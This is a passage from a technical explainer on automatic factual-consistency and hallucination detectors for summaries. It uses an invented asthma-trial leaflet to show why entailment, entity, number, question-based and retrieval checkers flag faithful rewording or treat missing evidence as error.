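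Copying is still a useful clue. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, trained versions of one summarisation model on examples with different amounts of copying and asked people to judge the output. For news headlines, 72% of the votes on the version that copied least were "faithful", compared with 89% for the version that copied most. So a detector that favours copied text will be right fairly often. But Ladhak and colleagues also used the human judgements to pick, for each article, a faithful headline that copied as little as possible. Of the votes on these headlines, 98% were "faithful", although only 64% of the words came from the articles. Heavy rewording makes errors more likely on average, but it is a poor reason to reject a particular sentence.

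### An experiment with harmless edits

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested newer detectors more directly. They used summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with the source and then corrected with as few changes as possible. A good detector should score the corrected versions higher. They also asked GPT-4 to rewrite the summaries in ways that shouldn't affect their accuracy, such as paraphrasing, replacing words with synonyms, simplifying complex sentences, shortening the text or reordering sentences. These rewrites should barely change a good detector's score.

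The harmless edits had too large an effect on the scores of SummaC, AlignScore and UniEval, which rates a text by answering yes-or-no questions about it. SummaC did worst because its score also failed to rise when people had corrected a real error. Scores from MiniCheck and UniEval often fell when a rewrite expressed the same meaning with a "not". A prompted language model was steadier. Ramprasad and Wallace also found that adding phrases with no factual content could raise the scores of most of these detectors.

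GPT-4 wrote the edits meant to be harmless, and Ramprasad and Wallace checked only a sample of them. Shortening and simplifying can remove a caution, as in sentence c, so some of the lower scores may have been justified. People wrote the corrections, however, so this problem doesn't explain why SummaC's scores failed to respond to them.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a similar experiment with seven types of edit on summaries of long documents. MiniCheck and UniEval had the steadiest scores. UniEval was one of the over-sensitive detectors in the earlier experiment, so a detector that is steady on one kind of text may not be steady on another.

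Anyone choosing a detector can run a small version of this test on their own material. They could take 20 sentences that human reviewers have accepted, reword each one in two ways, have a second person confirm that the meaning is unchanged, and count how often the detector's verdict changes. They should also include some real errors, because a detector that gives every sentence the same score would otherwise pass.

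### Giving the detector more of the source

The natural remedy for sentence a is a longer premise. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, compares each generated sentence with every chunk, keeps the sentence's best score, and averages these scores across sentences. The whole trial report fits into one chunk, so the premise would contain both the duration and the 19%.

But AlignScore can still misjudge a sentence because of its wording. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, give a sentence about mountains "2,000 ft" high whose score fell from 0.98 to 0.02 when they removed the comma from the number. Another sentence still scored 0.97 after they changed the name "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze". They trained a new version with extra examples in which a number was either rewritten correctly ("100" as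 "one hundred") or changed to a wrong one ("101"). This version scored the sentence without the comma at 0.86. That training may not help with "about a fifth", which rounds 19% instead of writing the same number another way.

*Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) generalises this idea by training a detector to give a sentence and its paraphrase the same verdict. The paraphrases come from translating a sentence into another language and back. The method improved results on 11 datasets and doesn't make the detector slower to run. But translating a sentence this way usually preserves its level of detail, so the training probably helps more with synonyms than with rounding or summarising.

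MiniCheck addresses combined sentences through its training data. Its developers broke claims into single facts and had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that support it only when read together. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all these sentences. When one sentence of a pair was left out, the resulting document usually no longer supported the claim. A model trained on such examples has to look for both halves of the evidence, as sentence a requires.

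On a benchmark of ten datasets, *MiniCheck* reports a balanced accuracy of 74.7% for its best version, 70.4% for AlignScore and 67.9% for the simpler version of SummaC. GPT-4 scored 75.3% but cost over 400 times as much to run as MiniCheck. The benchmark doesn't require a detector to combine evidence from distant parts of a document, so the results don't show how well MiniCheck would handle the government reports and chemistry papers.

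Zhang and colleagues designed their method, InFusE, for evidence that is spread out. It works in four steps:

1. Score every source sentence against the generated sentence, in both directions, and rank the source sentences.
2. Use the top source sentence as the premise and note the neutral probability.
3. Add the next source sentence and run the model again.
4. Stop when the neutral probability no longer falls, and use the entailment probability from just before that point.

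For sentence a, InFusE would start with the result sentence, and the neutral probability might be 0.60. Adding the sentence about the participants might lower the neutral probability to 0.14 and raise the entailment probability to 0.84, so a would pass. The distance between the two sentences doesn't matter, because InFusE picks them by score, not position.

InFusE's gains are modest. Averaged over seven types of summary, its AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.64 for the simpler version of SummaC and 0.59 for giving the entailment model the whole document. The whole-document method did badly because the model gave most faithful sentences an entailment score close to zero. On very short news summaries, where the documents are also short, it matched InFusE at 0.73. InFusE can also stop adding document sentences too early, when one more would have completed the evidence, and it runs the entailment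 model many more times.

*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) compares lightweight detectors and concludes that none of the tested methods that run the model only once per summary is usable for summaries. Scoring the text sentence by sentence against chunks of the source worked best, but took about twenty times as much computation.

For a document as short as the trial report, the simplest fix is to use all of it as the premise. For long documents, a detector trained to combine evidence, such as MiniCheck, seems the better starting point. If the evidence is scattered, the detector can be paired with a search for the relevant sentences.

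### Finding the unsupported part

A flag on a whole sentence tells a reviewer little about what is wrong. QASemConsistency, the method of Cattan and colleagues, breaks a sentence into short question-and-answer pairs, each covering one relation between a verb or event noun and something attached to it. Sentence a would give pairs such as these:

- What did something cut? Attacks.
- How much did something cut something? By about a fifth.
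- How long did something cut something? Over three months.

The detector then checks each pair against the source. If only the last pair fails, the reviewer knows to look for the trial's length and will quickly find the 12 weeks.

Cattan and colleagues had people label 3,098 such pairs from summaries, biographies and search-engine answers. For 27% of the verbs and event nouns, the source supported some pairs and not others, so a single verdict on each word would have hidden the difference. Annotators agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa (on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha) between 0.67 and 0.79. Earlier projects had reached 0.58 when annotators judged whole sentences and 0.35 when they marked individual words. The extra detail also helped annotators notice errors. In 10 of 74 news summaries that earlier annotators had passed, they found unsupported pairs, and they were clearly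 right in seven.

Automatic checking is less reliable. GPT-4o judged the pairs with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 82%, depending on the type of text, and MiniCheck with 70% to 78%. At these rates, a sentence with six pairs will often get at least one wrong verdict, so a hospital that rejected a sentence whenever one pair failed could get more false alarms than before. *MiniCheck* gives some support for this concern, since splitting sentences into separate facts before checking them lowered its best model's accuracy by 1.4 points, though it raised AlignScore's by 1.1. The pairs are more useful for helping a person review a flag than for deciding the verdict.

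The method also misses some distinctions. It doesn't separate adjectives from their nouns, so if a leaflet said "severe asthma" where the report said "moderate asthma", it would flag the whole phrase rather than just "severe". It treats "John missed the train and arrived late" and "John arrived late and missed the train" as the same, although they suggest different causes. For sentence d, it would report that the source doesn't support the link between tiotropium and "a bronchodilator", which is true but doesn't help the reviewer judge whether the definition is correct.

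### How the false alarms show in a log

A detector's log is much more useful if it records the premise and all three probabilities as well as the verdict. The numbers in the entries below are also invented.

| Generated sentence | Premise | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Result sentence only | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| a | Whole report | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| d | Whole report | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
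| f | Whole report | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| "The tiotropium group had 19% more attacks." | Whole report | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

When a sentence combines evidence, the source sentences closest to it often match only moderately well and come from different parts of the source. A quick test is to join the two best matches and run the model again. If the entailment probability jumps, as it does for a, the flag was probably a false alarm.

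A detector can still label a rejected paraphrase neutral when given the right premise. The reviewer can then change the sentence back towards the source one step at a time, for example by replacing "about a fifth" with "19%". If the score jumps after a change that doesn't alter the meaning, the wording caused the flag. A person has to judge whether the meaning is the same, because replacing "people with asthma" with "adults with moderate asthma" would also raise the score for c, and the original flag would then be right.

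For additions, by contrast, the neutral probability stays close to 1 whichever part of the source the detector uses. Since d and f look alike in the log, the reviewer has to check them against something other than the trial report. A high contradiction probability deserves attention first, because it is the most likely of these patterns to mean a real error.

Some flags come from how the detector handles text. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* describes false alarms on very short answers, such as "two", which give the model too little to compare with the source. It also describes false summaries that passed because the detector had cut the source off before the relevant passage. This truncation could also make a detector flag a correct sentence, so the log should record how much of the source the model received.

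The hospital can test whether a detector penalises rewording in general by taking the sentences its reviewers have accepted, leaving out those with added facts, and sorting the rest by the share of their words that also appear in the source. If the detector flags many more sentences in the half with less overlap, rewording is probably causing false alarms. The comparison should use only accepted sentences because reworded sentences contain more errors on average.

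## Why name, number and question checks flag correct rewording

An entity check looks for a text's names, dates and quantities in the source. It needs no entailment model and takes little compute, and a reviewer can see which word caused each flag. But writers tend to change names, dates and quantities when they simplify a text.

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, describe a basic version for news summaries:

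1. A standard language tool marks the names in the summary.
2. The check searches the source for each name, ignoring capital letters. Part of a name is enough, so "Obama" in the source supports "Barack Obama" in the summary.
3. The score is the share of names that the check finds.

Suppose the hospital runs a similar check that also covers drugs, diseases, dates and quantities, and flags any sentence containing an item that is missing from the trial report.

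| Sentence | Items | Missing from the report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | three months, a fifth | both | Flagged |
| b | lung disease | lung disease | Flagged |
| c | tiotropium, asthma | none | Passed |
| d | tiotropium, bronchodilator | bronchodilator | Flagged |
| e | tiotropium, steroid | steroid | Flagged |
| f | nine | nine | Flagged |
| g | none | none | Passed |

The check flags three of the four acceptable sentences. It passes the distortion, sentence c, because every name and number in that sentence also appears in the report. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that errors in how a summary connects names from the source are much harder to identify.

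Summaries by journalists fail this kind of check too. Nan and colleagues found that 96.6% of the names in CNN and Daily Mail summaries also appeared in the articles, but only 79.3% of those in the BBC collection did. They left out dates, times and numbers because these can take so many forms. Leaving them out when checking the trial report would clear sentence a, but it would also clear f, because "nine" is the only item in f that the check covers.

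### Names that the source doesn't use

Some false alarms come from aliases. A leaflet that called tiotropium by its brand name, Spiriva, would fail a check that simply searched the source for each name. In *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) count 18 ways of writing "United States of America" in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The usual remedy is entity linking. A program matches each name to a database entry, and the check compares entries instead of spellings. This lets an error through when the program picks the wrong entry, such as the country of Georgia instead of the American state. Matching part of a name is simpler but riskier, since "Michelle Obama" would pass if the source mentioned only Barack Obama.

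Sentence b fails because it uses a broader term. It would pass if the check used a medical vocabulary that lists asthma as a lung disease. But broader terms can introduce errors after words such as "no", so the check has to treat those sentences separately.

Writers add other names to explain something in the article. Dong and colleagues describe a BBC article about a fire in Wimblington. The journalist's summary correctly placed the fire in Cambridgeshire, which the article didn't mention, while a summarisation system wrongly placed it in Oxfordshire. In the BBC collection, 59.9% of the place names in journalists' summaries were missing from the articles. Dong and colleagues found 31.6% of these names by following a single Wikidata link from a name in the article.

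Following a second link found almost no more, but it raised the average number of facts per article from 790 to 5,365, which makes an invented name more likely to pass by accident. The database may also be incomplete or out of date. Dong and colleagues note that Wikidata listed Joe Biden as the American president, although the articles dated from before he took office.

### Numbers in another form

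*NumHG* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 27,746 news headlines with one number each and had people work out how each number followed from its article.

| How the headline number relates to the article | Share |
|---|---|
| Copied | 65.0% |
| A word in the article, digits in the headline | 17.4% |
| Digits in a different form | 8.3% |
| Rounded | 3.1% |
| Added, subtracted, multiplied or divided | 4.9% |
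| Taken from other text in the article | 1.3% |

A check that looked only for matching digits would therefore flag about a third of these correct numbers. Converting numbers to a common format before comparing them, including those written as words, would remove nearly three-quarters of those false alarms. This is the safest fix because it doesn't change any values.

*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a system that extracts measurements from papers on solar cells and deletes any number it can't find in the source paper. It accepts an efficiency of 21.3% if the source contains "21.30", "0.213" or "21%". Accepting "21%" is risky, because if the source gives only that figure, the system would also accept an extracted value of 21.4%, which nobody measured.

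A check that allows for rounding needs a tolerance, and any tolerance lets some errors through. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) checks answers about company accounts. For a calculated figure such as a profit margin, it picks a formula from 47 templates, finds the inputs in the accounts, repeats the calculation and accepts a difference of up to 0.5%. At that tolerance both roundings in sentence a would fail, since a fifth is about 5% more than 19%, and three months is about 8% longer than 12 weeks. Hedged wording, such as "approximately" and "roughly", accounted for 52% of the system's false alarms. Its recall was 90.2% overall but 71.4% for wrong values within 5% of the correct one.

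The hospital's tolerance of a tenth clears (a), but it would also accept "421 adults" where the report has 412. In a similar example from *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a citation gives 300 for the difference between 1,593 and 1,315. A language model correctly calculated 278 but still accepted 300 as "a reasonable approximation", although the benchmark counts it as an error. The hospital could allow a tolerance only where the text is visibly rounding, as in "about 400 adults", and require an exact match for figures like 421. But someone would still have to decide whether 300 is a fair rounding of 278.

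Some correct numbers are missing from the source because the writer got them by counting or adding. "The trial compared two treatments" is correct because the report lists tiotropium and placebo, but "two" isn't in the report. A program can count the items in a list, though it will get the wrong total if two items overlap. One headline that Huang and colleagues collected says that gunmen killed 35 people, while the article reports 19 deaths in one attack and 16 in another. A check that tries every sum and difference would accept this headline, but it would also accept many invented numbers. The articles average about 14 numbers each, which make 91 pairs and up to 182 sums and differences. Even with the short trial report, the check would accept "The trial ran in seven hospitals", because 19 minus 12 is 7. Restricting the check to suitable formulas, as Guo and colleagues do, makes such accidental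 matches less likely.

A number can also match the source and describe the wrong thing. One article in *NumHG* says police were investigating all 11 people in an Australian town and names three top suspects. Two summarisation systems wrote headlines that described all 11 as top suspects.

Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, address this by sorting quantities into seven types, such as dates, percentages and sums of money. A checker that used these types would not count the "12" in "12 weeks" as support for "12% fewer attacks". They also trained a model to judge quantities in context, using summaries in which they had substituted another quantity of the same type from the article. The model found about 71% of the substitutions, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

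### False alarms in financial summaries

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, measured how often a detector of this kind flags correct text. They used a general language model, and versions of it with extra training on financial material, to summarise 240 financial texts. Their detector looked for three kinds of invented content: amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion"; bare amounts, such as "3.3 billion"; and claims without a figure, such as "revenue increased". It flagged a claim without a figure if the claim's exact key word, here "increased", was missing from the source, so "revenue rose" would not count as support.

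Two annotators checked the detector on a sample of 50 texts.

| Level | Acceptable outputs flagged | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Currency amounts | 13.0% (7 of 54) | 1.1% (1 of 88) |
| Bare amounts | 3.8% (2 of 53) | 46.6% (34 of 73) |
| Claims without a figure | 12.0% (9 of 75) | 45.7% (16 of 35) |

Six of the seven false alarms on currency amounts occurred when the general model correctly repeated an amount from the source in a format such as "$X million". Faithful paraphrases triggered eight of the nine false alarms on claims without a figure. The detector had a low false-alarm rate on bare amounts, but it also missed nearly half the errors there.

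The sample has only 54 outputs, 7 of them false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. Li and Liu also dropped the cases on which the annotators disagreed. For claims without a figure, most of those disagreements involved the general model's outputs, where annotators were unsure about faithful paraphrases. The 12.0% may therefore be too low.

These false alarms made the less accurate model look better. On claims without a figure, the detector flagged 17.9% of the general model's summaries and 3.8% of those from one of the financial models. Li and Liu inspected a sample of the general model's flags and concluded that its true error rate on these claims was near zero. On currency amounts, where the detector was more reliable, it flagged 5.4% of the general model's summaries and 82.5% of that financial model's.

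### Estimating whether an addition is true

Cao and colleagues tried to separate true additions from false ones without looking anything up. Their method hides one name, date or number in a summary and calculates how probable it is in two ways:

prior = P(item | rest of the summary)

posterior = P(item | rest of the summary, source)

The prior is an item's probability according to a language model given only the rest of the summary. The posterior comes from a model that is also given the source and has been trained on pairs of articles and summaries to fill in missing items. An article about "Mr Juncker" addressing the European Parliament makes "Jean-Claude" much more probable, even though the first name isn't in it. Cao and colleagues expected the source to raise the probability of a false addition only a little. Their classifier uses the two probabilities, and whether the item appears in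 the source, to find the 20 most similar examples labelled by people, then classifies the item according to those labels.

The classifier correctly judged whether an item was true 91% of the time, compared with 81% for searching the article. A program that called every item true would have scored about 85%, because about that share of the items were true. When Cao and colleagues had the classifier sort items into supported, true additions and false additions, it found 85% of the true additions but only 56% of the false ones. About 39% of the items it labelled as true additions belonged in one of the other two groups.

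The method also has limits that matter for the leaflet. Cao and colleagues excluded items that misused the source, so their results don't cover distortions like c. They counted an addition as false if they could find no evidence either way, which suits f but may wrongly count an obscure fact as false. The models' knowledge also depends on their training. When they trained the second model on CNN and Daily Mail articles instead of BBC ones, it gave many true additions a very low probability. A correct statement about a new drug might get a low probability for the same reason. A model can also give a wrong word a high probability. It might find "steroid" quite likely in sentence e because many asthma inhalers contain steroids.

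### Turning sentences into questions

Question-based checks compare answers instead of searching for words. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, test a summary for errors in four steps:

1. Take each name and noun in the summary as an answer, and have a language model write a question for it.
2. Drop the question if a second model can't answer it correctly from the summary.
3. Have the second model answer the question from the source. It can also reply that the question is unanswerable.
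4. Score the match between the two answers, and average the scores.

The score for a match is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both answers. The invented questions below show how this works on the trial report.

| Sentence | Question | Answer in the sentence | Answer from the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Over what period did the drug cut attacks? | three months | 12 weeks | 0 |
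| a | By how much did the drug cut attacks? | about a fifth | 19% | 0 |
| c | What does tiotropium prevent? | attacks | attacks | 1 |
| c | In whom does tiotropium prevent attacks? | people with asthma | adults with moderate asthma | 0.57 |
| d | What is tiotropium? | a bronchodilator | unanswerable | 0 |
| e | What is tiotropium? | a steroid | unanswerable | 0 |

The distortion scores higher than the fair summary. No question tests the word "prevents", because the answers are always names or nouns. Comparing words also gives the false answer "12 months" a score of 0.5 against "12 weeks", while the fair rewording "three months" scores 0. Scialom and colleagues acknowledge that "ACL" likewise scores 0 against "Association for Computational Linguistics".

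The full QuestEval score also includes questions about the source that the summary should answer, so a leaflet can lose marks for leaving out the number of participants. On one set of news summaries, the full score correlated with human ratings of consistency at 0.42, while the part that tests for errors alone correlated at 0.47. An evaluator who only wants to find errors should use just that part.

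*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) improved answer comparison by using a model trained on human judgements of whether two answers match. Balanced accuracy was 77.5% with this model, 71.7% when answers were scored by the words they shared and 68.4% when they had to be identical. Such a model may rate "three months" as close to "12 weeks". It can't help with d, because the report contains no answer to compare.

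QAFactEval gives every unanswerable question a score of 0. When Fabbri and colleagues removed this penalty and used the model's most likely answer instead, balanced accuracy fell to 72.1%. They explain that this answer may be a phrase the source uses in another context, which can then match a false answer in the summary. But they ran this test on the SummaC benchmark, which counts true additions as errors, so the penalty may be less useful to a hospital that allows added definitions.

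The penalty also causes false alarms on general wording. One summary of an article about the band Twisted Sister contained the sentence "The band will perform two shows". The model classified the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so the correct answer scored 0. When Fabbri and colleagues forced the model to answer, its answer was "Twisted Sister", which scored 0.80.

A log should therefore record unanswerable questions separately from questions with conflicting answers. If a leaflet says the trial lasted 12 months and the report says 12 weeks, the reviewer can use the report to correct the leaflet. An unanswerable question such as "What is tiotropium?" needs an answer from outside the report, and that answer would also separate d from e.

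## Why retrieval checkers treat missing evidence as error

A retrieval checker can look up "What is tiotropium?" in a pharmacology reference, so it can accept sentence d and reject sentence e. But a search often finds no evidence for or against a claim, and the best-known checkers count that as an error.

Three of these checkers split a text into small claims, search for evidence on each one and give each a verdict:

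- *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks biographies against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.
- SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, also rewords vague claims so that they make sense alone, drops irrelevant ones and searches Google.
- *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that somebody could check, words them to stand alone, and reads the titles and snippets of up to ten Google results.

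The table shows how such a checker might handle four sentences from the leaflet. The search results are invented, and the checker has no access to the trial report.

| Sentence | Claims after splitting and rewording | Search result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | The people in the trial had a lung disease. | Pages about many other trials | Unsupported |
| d | Tiotropium is a bronchodilator; bronchodilators open the airways. | A reference that states both | Supported |
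| f | The tiotropium trial ran in nine hospitals. | Nothing about this trial's hospitals | Unsupported |
| g | The airways are pinched hoses. | Nothing relevant | Unsupported |

The checker clears the definition, but it gives b and g, which are acceptable, the same verdict as the fabrication.

### Splitting a sentence can change its meaning

Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, which is a good reason to split them.

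Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove the words that made it true. Suppose a draft says "Tiotropium may help adults whose usual inhaler isn't enough." A careless split gives "Tiotropium helps adults" and "The usual inhaler isn't enough." If a checker rejects either one, it flags the cautious original for a claim the writer didn't make.

Splitting a claim into separate facts can also lose the links between them. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that a 1968 karate victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation doesn't show that one strengthened the other. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

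Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested whether splitting texts helps by running the same checkers on whole and split versions, with evidence retrieved from Wikipedia or Google. These are the balanced accuracies for two of their datasets and two of their three splitting methods.

| Text | Checker | Not split | VeriScore's method | FActScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
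| Short Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore's method splits a ChatGPT answer into about nine claims, while VeriScore's produces about five. Hu and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off, because shorter claims are easier to judge but each extra claim adds another chance of a bad split or a failed search. Suppose each claim in a correct text has a 5% chance of wrongly failing, and one failure sinks the text. If the failures are independent, a text split into five claims fails 23% of the time and one split into nine fails 37% of the time. Hu and colleagues combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is less strict than failing the whole text for one claim but still penalizes a single low score heavily. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and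 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.62 but a harmonic mean of 0.14.

They also had GPT-4o look for mistakes in the splits and redo them. On the ChatGPT answers, this raised the accuracy of FActScore's method from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly better than not splitting at all. So bad splits probably caused most of the loss.

Splitting a claim into parts can help a checker more when each part comes with its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims this way raised balanced accuracy by about 5 points on one dataset. When every part came with the same evidence, that gain almost vanished, and accuracy on another dataset fell by about 5 points.

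Strong checkers seem to gain the least from splitting. *MiniCheck* reports that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4, at two to four times the cost. Current models are stronger still, so splitting probably won't improve their verdicts much.

### Rewording a claim can add facts to it

"It ran for 12 weeks" is useless as a search query unless "it" is identified. Seo and colleagues ran into this problem when they assembled examples from 14 benchmarks. They had a language model read each statement without its document and filtered out about 42% as ambiguous or unverifiable, including "This is not considered overpopulation."

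The remedy can work against splitting, because rewording an isolated fact puts other facts back in. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) points out this conflict. In an example from *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024), "The album was released in 2018" becomes a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. A page that gives the date but doesn't call the album a compilation no longer supports the whole claim. A model could likewise add an unsupported detail to sentence b by writing "the 2019 tiotropium trial", although neither the leaflet nor the report gives a year.

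Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers. They reworded the claims and had a model write articles that supported the original fact but left out one added in the rewording. Needless additions made a supported claim fail in 1.7% of cases with SAFE's rewording instructions and 9.6% with a simpler prompt. They designed the articles to expose the problem, so real pages might cause fewer failures. But a biography can contain dozens of claims, so even a low rate would produce regular false alarms.

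### Broad claims and analogies

Simplified text is often broad, and broad claims are hard to search for. Song and colleagues describe a claim that a journal published a systematic review on nicotine in 2019, but the claim doesn't identify the review. Sentence b has the same problem, because "the trial" could be any of hundreds. Other claims are too sweeping for a single passage to confirm. Checking that Germany "is maintaining its competitive edge" would require weighing many documents, and VeriScore uses only snippets. Song and colleagues read 40 claims that VeriScore had rejected and found no evidence that directly contradicted any of them.

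Analogies fail the check because the checker takes them literally. When SAFE processed an explanation of the pigment betacyanin, it extracted the claim that the pigment is like a superhero cape. VeriScore's instructions exclude such material, and human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, since Song and colleagues left out its relevance check to save time and money. VeriScore still extracts some text that isn't a claim. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two annotators examined 300 items that VeriScore had extracted as claims and agreed that 24 were not.

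### When "not found" counts as "false"

Song and colleagues had people read the search results for 320 claims. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and didn't settle the other 135. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore combines them with the unsettled claims under the label "unsupported". On these figures, 94% of the claims with that label would be unsettled rather than contradicted.

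FActScore's labels have a similar problem. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 claims that annotators had marked as not supported in biographies written by the search assistant PerplexityAI. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were missing from Wikipedia, and Min and colleagues thought it would have mentioned them if they were true. That reasoning is fair for a film star's role in *Cleopatra*, but weaker for an actor's donations to charity.

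Three more were mistakes by the annotators. One claim was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia confirms this on the newspaper's page but not on Arbore's. A checker that read only Arbore's page would give this obscure fact the same verdict as f, the invented nine hospitals.

The same effect may exaggerate how often models are wrong about little-known people. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Much of the drop presumably reflects real errors, because training data contains less about obscure people. But their Wikipedia pages are also likely to be shorter, and a true detail missing from the page counts as an error.

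The collection of documents a checker searches can affect the result more than the choice of model does. Amatya and colleagues compared several ways of training a model to be more factual. When they checked the models' biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote at length, and the ranking changed.

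In their audit of the 300 claims, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected, counting only claims on which the two annotators agreed. The annotators counted unsettled claims as unsupported, so both had found support for the other 35% of rejected claims. A VeriScore rejection therefore justifies rechecking a sentence but is a poor reason to delete it.

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared VeriScore's verdicts with human judgments on a sample of 958 scientific claims and found that they matched only 69% of the time. Even that figure may be too high, because the annotators relied mainly on VeriScore's own search results.

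### A three-way verdict and its cost

The obvious remedy is to give three verdicts: supported, contradicted and not found. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) does this, and it lets a judge call a claim refuted only if the evidence states something incompatible with it, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850. *LLMpedia* warns that without this rule, a judge tends to treat missing evidence as refutation, which inflates the count of false claims.

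Missing evidence does sometimes refute a claim. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) accepts a missing fact as a "no" only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. If the hospital's formulary has a complete list of steroid inhalers and tiotropium isn't on it, the omission refutes e. The two-sentence trial report is far from a complete description of the trial, so the fact that it doesn't mention hospitals doesn't refute f.

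The extra verdict has a price, which the 320 claims from Song and colleagues make clear.

| | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 176 |
| Flagged as an error | 144 | 9 |
| Left undecided | 0 | 135 |

The three-way checker labels far fewer claims as errors, but it decides only 185 of the 320 claims, a coverage of 58%, and someone has to deal with the other 135. A report could easily hide this by stating that 95% of the decided claims were supported and leaving out the coverage. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) guards against this by dividing the number of supported claims by all claims, which gives 55% here, and reporting coverage separately, so a system can't improve its main score by making evidence hard to find.

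Song and colleagues also found that models did worse when prompted to choose among three verdicts instead of two. Some abstentions are mistakes. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines 33 claims that a checker left at "not enough information" although it had complete evidence. In some cases the judge abstained, for example because it treated "started living" as ambiguous when it meant "was born". In about as many, a later validation step changed the judge's verdict.

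A checker can fail a claim when it finds no evidence for it, as the hospital's rule requires. But the reviewer needs to know why the claim failed, because an unconfirmed definition might pass with a better reference, while a contradicted one has to be corrected or removed. The log should therefore keep the search query and a copy of the pages found. Ding and colleagues saved the web pages their annotators used, which is sensible because pages change.

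### Labels that are too strict

Benchmarks can count a checker as correct when it treats missing evidence as error. Seo and colleagues used 14 benchmarks, some of which had separate labels for contradicted and unsupported statements, but they merged the two labels, following earlier practice. A detector tested this way does not score higher for distinguishing them.

The original labels also seem to have been too strict. After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the debatable examples, the number of unsupported statements fell from 869 to 693, while supported ones rose from 872 to 897. More than half of the corrected labels must therefore have changed from unsupported to supported. However, they used language models to select the examples for review, and models that too readily accept statements as supported would mostly flag labels that looked too strict.

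Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16% figure for bad or debatable labels to the full benchmarks, because they filtered and balanced the examples first. Like people, good models disagree more often on the debatable examples. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 69% of them, compared with 85% of the clear ones. Before relying on a benchmark, an evaluator could read 50 of its "unsupported" examples and count how many contradict the document and how many add something it doesn't mention.

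### True facts that excuse false claims

Retrieval checkers can also make the opposite mistake and accept a false statement. Suppose a draft says "The trial found that tiotropium opens the airways." The trial counted attacks, and its report doesn't mention airways. A checker might split the sentence into "The trial tested tiotropium" and "Tiotropium opens the airways", and find support for both. Neither claim includes the false part, which is that the trial found this effect.

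A search can also return a page about the wrong subject. Another tiotropium trial may well have run in nine hospitals, and a page about it would seem to confirm f. Gunjal and Durrett studied this problem with 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. When the claims were left unchanged after splitting, the checker was right about only 22% of the unsupported ones. The best rewording raised this to 39%. Rewording therefore has to add enough detail to keep errors from getting through, but not so much that it causes false alarms.

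Even if the search finds the right drug, a lenient judge, like a careless annotator, could accept sentence c on evidence from other asthma studies. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a passage counts as support only if it entails the full claim.

Averages can hide such errors. VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, even one irrelevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 points for models that wrote long answers, though their filter also removed some relevant claims. A leaflet containing only d and f would score 67%, because d makes two true claims and f makes one invented claim. Adding seven true facts about the lungs would raise the score to 90%, even though the leaflet would still contain the invented claim about nine hospitals.

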